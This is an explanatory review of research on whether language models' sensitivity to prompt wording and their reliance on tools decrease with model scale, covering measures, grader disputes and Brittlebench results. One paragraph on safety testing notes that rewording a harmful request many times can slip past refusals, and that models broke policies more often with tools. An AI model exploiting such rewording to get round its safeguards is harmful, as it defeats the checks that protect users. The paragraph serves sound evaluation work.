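# Prompt sensitivity, tool dependence and model scale

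## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Two properties make its capability hard to judge. Prompt sensitivity, or prompt brittleness, is how much the model's answers or scores change when someone alters the prompt without changing its meaning. Tool dependence is how much the model's performance relies on other programs, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. It is natural to expect both weaknesses to shrink as developers build larger models. Testing this requires some care about what counts as a changed prompt, a useful tool and a larger model.

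A model might be asked what fraction of a sample of iodine-131 remains after 20 days and given the options 0.08, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.40. It needs one fact, that iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, and one calculation, 2 to the power of −2.5, which gives about 0.18. The same question can be presented in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the templates that four software libraries wrap around the same benchmark questions. Two of the four come from OpenAI. One opens with an instruction, includes a request to think step by step, labels the options "A)" to "D)" and requires a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. The other starts with the question, labels the options "(A)" to "(D)" and puts the request for a letter at the end.

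Without a tool, the model must recall the half-life and work out the power unaided. With a calculator, it only has to recall the half-life, and with web search it can look the half-life up. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed form that names the tool and what it should do. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and continues. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test of 44 reasoning tasks, includes a comparison that tests nine models on the same tasks with no tools, with a calculator, with code execution, with web search, and with all three at once.

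A meaning-preserving variant is a reworded, reformatted or misspelt prompt whose correct answer is unchanged. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the phrase "meaning-preserving prompts". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the change leave the expected answer the same and not remove information the model needs to reach it. A typo in "remains", extra spaces and quotation marks around the iodine question all meet this criterion. Replacing "remains" with "has decayed" does not, because the correct answer becomes 0.82. Shuffling the options is a borderline case because the correct fraction is still 0.18 but its letter may change, in which case whoever marks the test has to update the answer key.

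The grader is the rule or model that decides whether an answer is correct. For multiple-choice tests, it is usually a pattern-matching rule that looks for a letter. For coding tests, it runs the model's code, and for open questions it is often a second language model. A model that works out the iodine problem but writes "about 18 per cent" without a letter may get no credit from a pattern-matching rule. A change of format can therefore change a score even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

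The harness surrounds the model and the grader. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and adds up grades, from the agent harness, which passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. In practice, "harness" covers both, including the instructions, the tools, the limit on steps and the way the software trims or stores the growing text. For example, in Bellam (2026), *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, every model in the main comparison had to find the code that needed changing to fix a reported software issue. The models all had the same system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the task), at most 30 turns and at most 4,000 characters of any tool's output.

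A benchmark score is the share of questions that a grader marks correct for one model, under one prompt template, one harness and one setting for how randomly the model picks its words. The tool gain is the score with a tool minus the score without it, all else equal. Keeping all else equal is hard because the prompt has to describe the tool for the model to use it, so adding the tool also changes the prompt.

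### Three meanings of scale

People who call a model large may have any of three quantities in mind.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. "Dense" models use all their parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a single count describes their size. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. Such a model has a total count and a much smaller active count. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both for two models with openly available parameters. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion active, and the smaller has 20.9 billion in total and 3.6 billion active. The larger model is 5.6 times the size of the smaller by total count, but only 1.4 times by active count.

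Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. It grows with the number of active parameters and the amount of training text, so a small model trained for a long time can use more compute than a bigger one trained briefly. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of chip time and the smaller took a little over a tenth of that, a wider gap than either parameter count would suggest. Training compute includes both pre-training, in which the model learns to continue a large body of text, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. What else to include can be disputed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it, and asks whether a large model's compute should count towards a small model that learns from its output.

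Reasoning effort is how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A user can raise it at the time of use without changing the model's parameters. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford likewise treats compute used for training and compute used for answering as separate kinds of scaling. The gpt-oss models accept low, medium or high effort, which the user sets with a keyword in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". Comparing a large model on low effort with a small one on high effort therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of effort. With these models, raising the effort also means editing the prompt, though the edit changes the instruction and so is not a meaning-preserving variant.

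In what follows, model scale means parameters or training compute, and reasoning effort goes by its own name.

### Families and generations

Studying the effect of size requires models that differ in size and little else. The closest available option is a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains similarly and releases together. The best-controlled family is *Pythia* (2023), whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. Its developers designed it for this kind of research, but it is small and old by current standards.

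More recent families are larger, and their members differ in more than size. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family from the Chinese company Alibaba with six dense models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. The developers trained the smaller models partly by distillation, using the outputs of the larger ones. If a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 32-billion one turn out equally sensitive to wording, one possible reason is that the smaller model acquired its sensitivity from a larger one.

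A model generation is one release in a series, and a new generation usually changes data, training and size together. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the developers doubled the amount of pre-training text, increased coverage from 29 languages and dialects to 119, altered the architecture and added a mode for extended reasoning. A newer generation isn't always bigger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A finding that GPT-5 is steadier than GPT-4.5 would therefore describe a difference between two products but provide very little evidence about the effect of scale.

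### Reasons to expect a fall, a rise or neither

The two questions are whether prompt sensitivity falls as model scale grows, and whether tool dependence does, with other factors held as constant as possible. In both cases, there are reasonable arguments for a fall, a rise and no change.

Most people's first guess is that prompt sensitivity falls as models grow. A larger model trained on more text has met more ways of saying the same thing, so it should be better at working out what the writer wants. Romanou and colleagues describe this as a common assumption in the field that has been weakly tested. Sensitivity could also fall because larger models are more confident in the correct answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.50 and its nearest rival 0.40, and a rewording shifts 0.06 from the first to the second. The rival now leads by 0.46 to 0.44, and the answer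 flips. A larger model that starts at 0.90 and 0.05 would keep the same answer after the same shift. Its answers are steadier because it knows the subject better, and it may be no better at interpreting the wording. If a harder question left it as unsure as the small model, the same shift would flip its answer too.

Sensitivity might rise with scale because developers post-train their models on particular layouts, and a model can come to rely on them. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on its own chat format, which marks who is speaking and which parts of the output the user should see, and it warns that the models need this format handled properly to perform at their best. If developers do more of this training on their largest models, those models could lose more performance when the layout changes. Greater capability may also increase sensitivity. A very weak model that picks option A whatever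 the question says will give the same answer when the prompt changes, while a model that responds to its prompt can also respond to parts that shouldn't affect the answer.

Or size may hardly matter, because the cause lies in something that small and large models share. A language model takes in text as tokens rather than letters. A component called the tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and a typo or a stray space can make it cut the same sentence quite differently. The Qwen3 models all share one tokenizer, and the two gpt-oss models share another. Any problem that starts in the tokenizer therefore affects every size in the family, though a larger model might still recover from it better.

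The argument that tool dependence falls with scale is based on headroom, the room left for a tool to help because the model fails without it. A larger model remembers more facts, such as half-lives, and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, so a search engine or calculator adds less. Bellam describes a similar premise behind many tools for programming agents, that the tool supplies the codebase structure the model lacks.

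But using a tool also takes skill, which is why the gain from tools might be expected to rise with model size. The model must notice that it needs help, write a sensible query, pick the relevant line out of the result and act on it. A small model may have plenty of headroom and still fail to turn a good search result into a correct answer. Training also pushes toward a rise if it teaches a model to use a browser or a code interpreter by habit. Training need not create that habit, since OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to run both with and without such tools. Headroom and skill can also have opposing effects, so the gain might be greatest at some middle size, and a straight line fitted to the results would miss that peak.

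*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) separates questions that a model can answer from its training, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, from questions about the live state of the world, such as the current weather in Paris. Models of every size depend completely on the tool for the second kind, so on a test with many such questions, tool dependence will hold steady as models get larger.

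### What depends on the answers

Scoring a model on a single prompt is common and takes little compute. If prompt sensitivity decreases with scale, the practice is tolerable for the largest models and misleading mainly for small ones. If sensitivity varies between models in some other way, a ranking made with one template partly reflects which models happen to suit that template. Readers often cannot check whether this has happened. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests, notes that benchmark administrators often do not report the prompt or randomness setting they used. One of the OpenAI libraries mentioned above also sends different system messages to different models, so models tested with the same template may still receive different prompts.

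The second question bears on cost. The practical hope, according to Bellam, is that a small, cheap model with tools can do a large one's work without further training. Showing that tools help less as models grow would not be enough to justify that hope. In an invented example, a tool raises a small model's score from 20 to 35 per cent and a large model's from 60 to 65. The small model gains three times as much but still scores 25 points below the large model without the tool. A buyer cares mostly about whether small models catch up, which is a separate question from whether they gain more.

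Both questions matter more in safety testing. A typical test sends a model harmful requests and counts refusals. If a model complies with 2 per cent of the wordings of some request, a test with one wording will most likely record a refusal, but a user who tries 20 wordings has about a one-in-three chance of getting through, assuming the attempts are independent. Paturi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models broke their policies more often with tools than without them, given identical prompts. If wording reliably made no difference to larger models, one careful test might be enough for them. Until somebody has shown that for the model in question, a refusal is evidence only about the wording and tools tested.

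## How prompt sensitivity is measured

If a model answers 100 questions under five prompt templates, the results form a table with a row for each question and a column for each template. Each cell is 1 if the grader accepted the answer and 0 if it did not. Some measures of prompt sensitivity compare the column averages, which are the model's scores under each template. Others compare the cells within each row to check whether the same question gets the same result each time. A model can look steady on one kind of measure and unsteady on the other, so a claim that larger models are more robust means little without a stated measure.

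### How the score moves

Suppose the five templates give scores of 52, 58, 60, 61 and 64 per cent. The range is the highest score minus the lowest, here 12 points. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) traces this measure to earlier work by Melanie Sclar and co-workers, who called it the performance spread. The standard deviation describes how far a typical score lies from the average. The average here is 59 and the squared distances from it average 16, so the standard deviation is the square root of 16, or 4 points.

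The worst case is the lowest score, 52. Researchers often report it as a drop from the original prompt's score, so if the original scored 60, the drop is 8 points. This treats the original as the baseline, although it is only one wording among many. If the benchmark's developers happened to pick a wording that suits the model, almost every variant will show a drop.

Adding a template can widen the range but never narrow it, so the range tends to grow with the number of templates. If a model's scores over all possible templates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected range is about 7 points with three templates, 13 with 12 and 20 with 100, even though the model is equally sensitive in each case. The worst-case score similarly tends to fall as templates are added, while the standard deviation has no comparable tendency to grow. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025)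 checked this in *Flaw or Artifact?* using ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Their measures of variance and ranking were about the same with 12 templates as with more than 100.

The problem can arise within a single study. Romanou and colleagues group their alterations and report the worst drop in each group. The word-level group contains six alterations: typos, deleted common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words. The groups for padding, added context and paraphrase contain three each. Even if every alteration had the same average effect and spread, the worst of six would fall about 1.5 times as far below the average as the worst of three. It is therefore fair to compare two models on the word-level group, but comparing that group with the paraphrase group is biased against word-level changes.

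A change in ranking is a different sort of measure, because it belongs to a set of models. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. For K models and two templates, let d be the difference between a model's rank under one template and its rank under the other. The correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K(K² − 1)).

The rank correlation between two orderings equals 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Hua and colleagues average it over every pair of templates. Romanou and colleagues compare the order under the original prompt with the order after each alteration.

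Rank correlation depends on how many models are compared. If two adjacent models swap places and nothing else changes, the correlation is 0.80 among four models and 0.96 among seven. It also depends on the gaps between scores, because a trivial change can reorder models that are nearly tied, while even large changes leave widely separated models in the same order. Rank correlation is useful to leaderboard readers, but it cannot establish whether a large model is less sensitive than a small one.

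### How the answers move

Changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two templates. It gets questions 1 to 60 right under the first, and questions 1 to 40 and 61 to 80 right under the second. It scores 60 per cent both times, so the range and standard deviation of its scores are zero. Yet 40 per cent of its answers flip between right and wrong.

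Researchers may count flips in correctness, where a right answer becomes wrong or the reverse, or flips in the answer itself, which also include moves from one wrong option to another. On the iodine question, one model might choose 0.29 under every wording while another switches between 0.08, 0.29 and 0.40. Both are wrong every time, and Chatterjee and colleagues object that accuracy measures cannot distinguish them. Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define sensitivity for classification tasks by changes in the model's predictions across rephrasings, which requires no answer key. They also measure consistency, or how much predictions vary across rephrasings for items in the same class.

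The number of questions that flip at least once grows with the number of wordings tested, much as the range does. If a model answers a question correctly under 90 per cent of wordings, two wordings drawn at random will produce one right and one wrong answer 18 per cent of the time. Among 12 wordings, the chance of at least one such disagreement is about 72 per cent. The pairwise disagreement rate is therefore safer for comparing studies that use different numbers of wordings.

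Chatterjee and colleagues also propose an index based on the model's probabilities. They take the model's response to one prompt variant and calculate how probable that response would be under another. The index is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, divided by the number of tokens in the response and averaged over all pairs of variants. If a one-token answer has probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, that comparison contributes 0.41, even if the model gives the same answer both times. The index can therefore detect that a preference has weakened before any answer changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, likewise find that a model can be internally unstable even when its output stays the same.

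The choice of variants can matter as much as the choice of measure. For the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Chatterjee and colleagues obtained an index of 0.09 for spelling errors, 0.11 for paraphrases and 1.11 for changes of template on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On open-ended instructions, the index was higher for paraphrases (0.25) than for templates (0.15), and was 0.12 for spelling errors. The high template figure on MMLU may come partly from the answer format. If one template calls for a letter and another for a number, "B" is an improbable reply to the second, even from a model that would pick the same option under both.

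### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues use the whole table of right and wrong answers at once. Let Y be the value of a randomly drawn cell, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like any variable that takes only these two values, Y has variance p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy over the whole table. The variance is greatest, at 0.25, when accuracy is 50 per cent, and it shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 0 or 100 per cent.

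Part of this variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and the rest because the model gets the same question right under some variants and wrong under others. To separate the two, let pᵢ be the share of variants under which the model gets question i right.

- The item part is the variance of pᵢ across questions, which equals the mean of pᵢ² minus p².
- For a single question, the variance across variants is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong. The prompt part is the mean of this quantity over all questions, which equals p minus the mean of pᵢ².

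When the two parts are added, the mean of pᵢ² cancels and p − p² remains, which is p(1 − p). So

Var(Y) = item part + prompt part,

with nothing left over. Statisticians call this identity the law of total variance. Romanou and colleagues divide the prompt part by the total and call the result a brittleness score. The term used here is the prompt share.

In the example with 40 flipped answers, pᵢ is 0.5 for 40 of the 100 questions. Each of these has a variance of 0.25, so the prompt part is 0.10. The total is 0.24, so the prompt share is 42 per cent, even though the score did not change. Twice the prompt part is the chance that two independently drawn variants give different outcomes on a randomly chosen question. Romanou and colleagues ran each question once per variant, so their prompt part includes any noise between repeated runs, and they treat it as an upper bound.

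The share needs care because it is a fraction, and its denominator depends on accuracy. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | about 95% |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Prompt part | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Prompt share | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that two variants disagree on a question | 24% | 6% |

Model B changes its outcome a quarter as often as Model A, yet its prompt share is larger. Model B makes few errors, so its results vary little, but wording accounts for most of that variance. The two measures therefore disagree about which model is more brittle. The prompt share reasonably measures how much of a model's success and failure depends on wording rather than on which question it faces, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will run into trouble.

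To calculate a model's overall share, Romanou and colleagues add up the prompt parts and the totals across benchmarks, then divide the first sum by the second. A benchmark on which the model scores 60 per cent therefore has nearly five times the weight of one on which it scores 95 per cent. The overall share mostly describes the model's behaviour on benchmarks where it does neither very well nor very badly, and these may differ between a large model and a small one.

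### The ceiling effect

The range, the standard deviation and the worst drop are all in percentage points, and points near 100 per cent are harder to gain or lose than points in the middle. If p is the score as a proportion, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a score of 60 per cent gives odds of 1.5 and a score of 95 per cent gives odds of 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these numbers, 0.41 and 2.94. Suppose a helpful wording adds 0.5 to any model's log-odds and an unhelpful one subtracts 0.5, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.65.

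| Usual score | Score with the unhelpful wording | Score with the helpful wording | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 71% | about 24 points |
| 80% | 71% | 87% | about 16 points |
| 95% | 92% | 97% | about 5 points |

The underlying effect of wording is equally strong in every row, but the spread at 95 per cent is about a fifth of the spread at 60 per cent. Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones from the same family. Their higher scores alone would therefore give them a smaller range, standard deviation and worst drop on the same test, making them look more robust even if greater size had not changed how they respond to wording.

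The smaller spread still benefits users, since fewer answers go wrong. But a researcher who wants to know whether scale changes a model's response to wording has to remove the effect of accuracy. One way is to compare a small model on easy questions with a large model on hard ones, chosen so that both score about the same. Another is to report the change in log-odds.

With log-odds, a single lucky answer can dominate the comparison for a very strong model. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 60 to 61 correct answers adds 0.04 to the log-odds, a rise from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, and at 100 correct the log-odds are infinite. Log-odds also don't correct for guessing, which keeps a very weak model at about 25 per cent on a four-option test under any wording. As the models in a family improve from guessing to near-perfect scores, their sensitivity in percentage points may first rise and then fall,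 even if they cope with rewording equally well once they know the subject.

A single model's scores can also vary less on instructions where its average is higher. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one model to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, a second to respond to all 132,000 prompts and a third to rate the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average ratings had smaller standard deviations, and a straight line accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. They call this relation a scaling law, but every response came from the same model, so it does not show how model size affects sensitivity. Their explanation is that technical terms and explicit directions leave the model less room for interpretation.

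Some of the relation could have a simpler cause. One poor response among good ones lowers the average rating and widens the spread, whatever the instruction contained. For example, ten ratings of 95 and one of 40 have an average of 90 and a standard deviation of about 16. If the poor response had also earned 95, the average would be 95 and the standard deviation zero.

### The dispute over graders

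Grading mistakes affect every measure that uses correctness. Hua and colleagues argue that graders cause much of the sensitivity reported in the literature. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The other three required written answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

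Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which GPT-4o helped to write. All seven models were tested on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, whose long stories ruled out three of the four open models (all but Llama-3.1-8B). The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels and required answer format. One requires a full sentence that names the chosen option, while another ends with "Response:". The models always generated the most probable next token, which keeps random variation low.

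Hua and colleagues then compared rigid scoring with grading by a language model. On the multiple-choice tests, rigid scoring took the option to which the tested model assigned the highest probability as its answer. On NarrativeQA, it counted the words that the model's answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks against "50 years". For the model grading, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the reference answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

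On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Using Gemini as the grader reduced the standard deviation to 0.005 and raised the average rank correlation among the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. Under rigid scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of these four models.

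A good rule can grade as well as a model. On MATH, the rule simplified algebraic expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as Gemini's. Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, and the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when the grader changed. They conclude that the variability had always come from the scoring and that recent models were not what reduced it.

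The multiple-choice comparison changes both the grader and what is graded. Rigid scoring uses the probabilities the model assigns to the options, while Gemini grades a written response. If a template asks for a sentence that begins with "I have chosen", the model's most likely next word is "I", and the probabilities of the bare option labels at that point may have little to do with what it would eventually choose. The large improvement on ARC-Challenge is good evidence against extracting answers from option probabilities, but weaker evidence about graders that look for a letter in a written response. NarrativeQA is a cleaner test because the word-counting rule and Gemini both graded written responses. There the rank correlation rose to 0.87, from a starting value that the paper gives as 0.59 in one place and 0.40 in another.

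The high correlations for all seven models also need careful interpretation. On GPQA with Gemini as grader, the correlation is 0.90 for all seven models but 0.50 for the four open ones. Adding three models can raise the correlation without making any individual model steadier, because each swap in the ranking counts for less and, if the added models are clearly stronger, they stay at the top under almost any template.

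Hua and colleagues checked Gemini's verdicts against human ones. For each benchmark, they sampled 50 questions and took one model's answers under all 12 templates, which gave 600 answers per benchmark. They used Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the rest. Three students marked every answer, and their majority verdicts mostly agreed with Gemini's. On GPQA, however, only 26 of the 50 questions (52 per cent) were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. For the other 24, whether the answer was right depended on the template. Rigid scoring cannot explain this, because people marked the answers, and that limits how far the conclusion of Hua and colleagues can go.

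Hua and colleagues present this check as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. The low standard deviations support that claim for overall scores but not for individual answers, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the average. Still, agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, for the reason given earlier. The study also reports a fairer measure, Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the templates agree on every question and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. When outcomes are either right or wrong, the prompt share with 12 templates is (1 − kappa) × 11/12. The last column of this table gives the prompt share calculated from each reported kappa.

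| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, Gemini as grader | Same correctness under all 12 templates (human marking) | Prompt share, calculated from kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% | 20% |
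| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% | 19% |

The two rank correlations in each row cover the same models. The human figures come from one model and 50 questions per benchmark, so they are rough. The MATH templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording.

Even when people graded the answers, the template accounted for between a fifth and a third of the variance in correctness. Romanou and colleagues put the prompt's share at roughly half for most of their open models and above a quarter for commercial ones. The two studies used different models and variants, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they are much closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Better grading removes most of the very large swings in multiple-choice scores, but the answers still vary substantially.

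A model used as a grader can also be sensitive to the wording of its prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reply to Hua and colleagues that if a grader absorbs a benchmark's prompt sensitivity, the grader's own sensitivity needs to be measured. They gave 25 models four kinds of grading task, each with two differently worded versions of the same instructions. They also repeated identical instructions to measure how often each grader disagreed with itself without any rewording. Beyond that baseline, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from one to five. The loss was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the response that people preferred and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Once they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses on coherence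 and truth clearly exceeded their 2-point threshold for practical importance.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind, comparing two equivalent grading prompts on ten questions with 20 trials each. The majority verdict was the same under both prompts on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and on seven for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate of agreement reliably.

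These results cast only limited doubt on Hua and colleagues' findings. The graders in *JudgeSense* had no reference answer, whereas Gemini only had to decide whether a response matched an answer it was given. Hua and colleagues also kept the grading prompt fixed for each benchmark, so a different prompt might have raised or lowered all 12 scores but would not by itself have made them differ from one another. Comparisons between studies are at greater risk, because one group's grading prompt may be stricter than another's.

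The choice of grader made a difference in one case. The standard deviation of Gemini's ARC-Challenge scores across templates was 0.020 when Gemini graded its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. For most of the other models, the two graders gave very similar figures.

Minimal prompts may also increase apparent sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts with prompts that spell out the task, on three classification tasks and six models. The fuller prompts gave higher scores and lower variance. On this account, a minimal prompt doesn't specify what kind of answer to write, so small changes in wording have large effects. A study that uses minimal prompts will therefore find more sensitivity than one that uses complete instructions, even with the same models and a perfect grader.

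Researchers also have to decide whether a badly formatted answer is a mistake. Hua and colleagues want to know whether the model can answer the question, so they accept a correct answer in any form. But if a program has to read the output, a correct answer in the wrong form is a failure. Romanou and colleagues are stricter on the multiple-choice tests. Their models may reason freely but must put the final letter inside a marked answer field. A rule extracts the answer only from that field, so a correct answer elsewhere scores zero. However, they use the same format instruction in every prompt variant, while many of Hua and colleagues' templates vary it. Keeping the instruction fixed removes one common cause of formatting failures.

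## Whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and co-workers reported that changing only the format of a prompt could move a model's score by up to 76 points on some tasks, according to Su, Zhang and colleagues in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025). In 2024, two groups compared models and disagreed about whether larger ones are less sensitive to prompts.

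In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models on four benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and measured sensitivity with the pairwise disagreement rate from the previous section. They concluded that larger models are more robust. The least sensitive model was one of the largest, Llama 3 70B, but the next two were small, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the Qwen1.5 models were about equally sensitive from 7B to 72B.

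Zhuo and colleagues did find a difference between the Qwen1.5 models when they put worked examples in the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, four models from 7 to 110 billion parameters were about equally sensitive without examples. As the number of examples rose to seven, the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones. This may be because larger models make better use of examples that show what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

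Using their probability-based index, Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce prompt sensitivity. The eight models in their main comparison all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is better evidence about training than about size. For spelling errors on MMLU, the index was more than twice as high for base OLMo 7B as for base Llama 3 8B, which is nearly the same size.

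### Eight models and fifteen alterations

*Brittlebench* covers more kinds of alteration and includes two commercial models. Romanou and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion, Llama 3.3 at 70 billion, Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting). The six multiple-choice benchmarks were MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

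The 15 alterations fall into four groups. The first is the six kinds of word-level noise listed in the previous section. The second is padding, which puts five spaces, five quotation marks or five line breaks at each end of the prompt. The third is added context, which is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. The fourth is plain paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, which change the vocabulary, change the sentence structure or reword the question freely.

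The default setting for word-level typos selects each word with a probability of one half, which is more than most people would mistype by accident. Still, GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, missing common words, merged words or split words, and flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. Three human annotators checked a smaller sample and mostly agreed with GPT-5.

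The table gives the drop from the original prompt, in percentage points, for the most harmful alteration in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column is the mean of the four groups.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
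| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |

Romanou and colleagues write that these results challenge the assumption that scale resolves prompt sensitivity. That is fair if "resolves" means "removes", since Claude Opus 4.5 still loses more than six points to word-level noise. Their table gives less support to the stronger claim that scale makes no difference. The average drop halves between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the loss to word-level noise falls at every step up in size within the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families.

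However, the fall is slow. Qwen3's loss from word-level noise is 9.27 points with 4 billion parameters and 7.54 with 32 billion. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are much wider than that difference, at 5.0 to 17.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 to 15.6 for the larger. These intervals reflect how much the averages would vary with a different selection of benchmarks. Both models were tested on the same six benchmarks, so the difference between them could still be consistent even though the intervals overlap, but the paper gives no interval for the difference.

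Padding does not follow this pattern, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 loses more than twice as much as either the smaller or the larger model. Nearly all of that loss comes from quotation marks. The model loses 16.5 points with five quotation marks at each end, 1.6 with line breaks and none with spaces. The quotation marks are why it has the worst average in the family. Without the padding group, the averages would fall steadily with size, from 3.75 to 3.35 to 2.95 points.

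Part of the improvement in the Llama family may come from following the answer format better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9 per cent with quotation marks around the prompt. When the prompt also contained worked examples, it scored 10.7 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Most likely, many of its responses had no letter in the required answer field. If so, the low scores are weak evidence that the small model misunderstood the questions.

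Models of the same size can differ in how sensitive they are to prompts. The average drop for Llama 3.3 70B is 1.5 points smaller than for the earlier Llama 3.1 70B, a larger difference than between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Much of this difference comes from personas, since adding one to the prompt lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B by 5.3 points and that of Llama 3.3 70B by 1.0.

Results with worked examples also qualify the findings of *ProSA*. When Romanou and colleagues added examples to the prompt, typos lowered the score of Qwen3 32B, the largest of the three models, by 18.3 points, compared with 8.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 9.0 for the smallest. Examples may help large models cope with a different template but not with misspelt questions.

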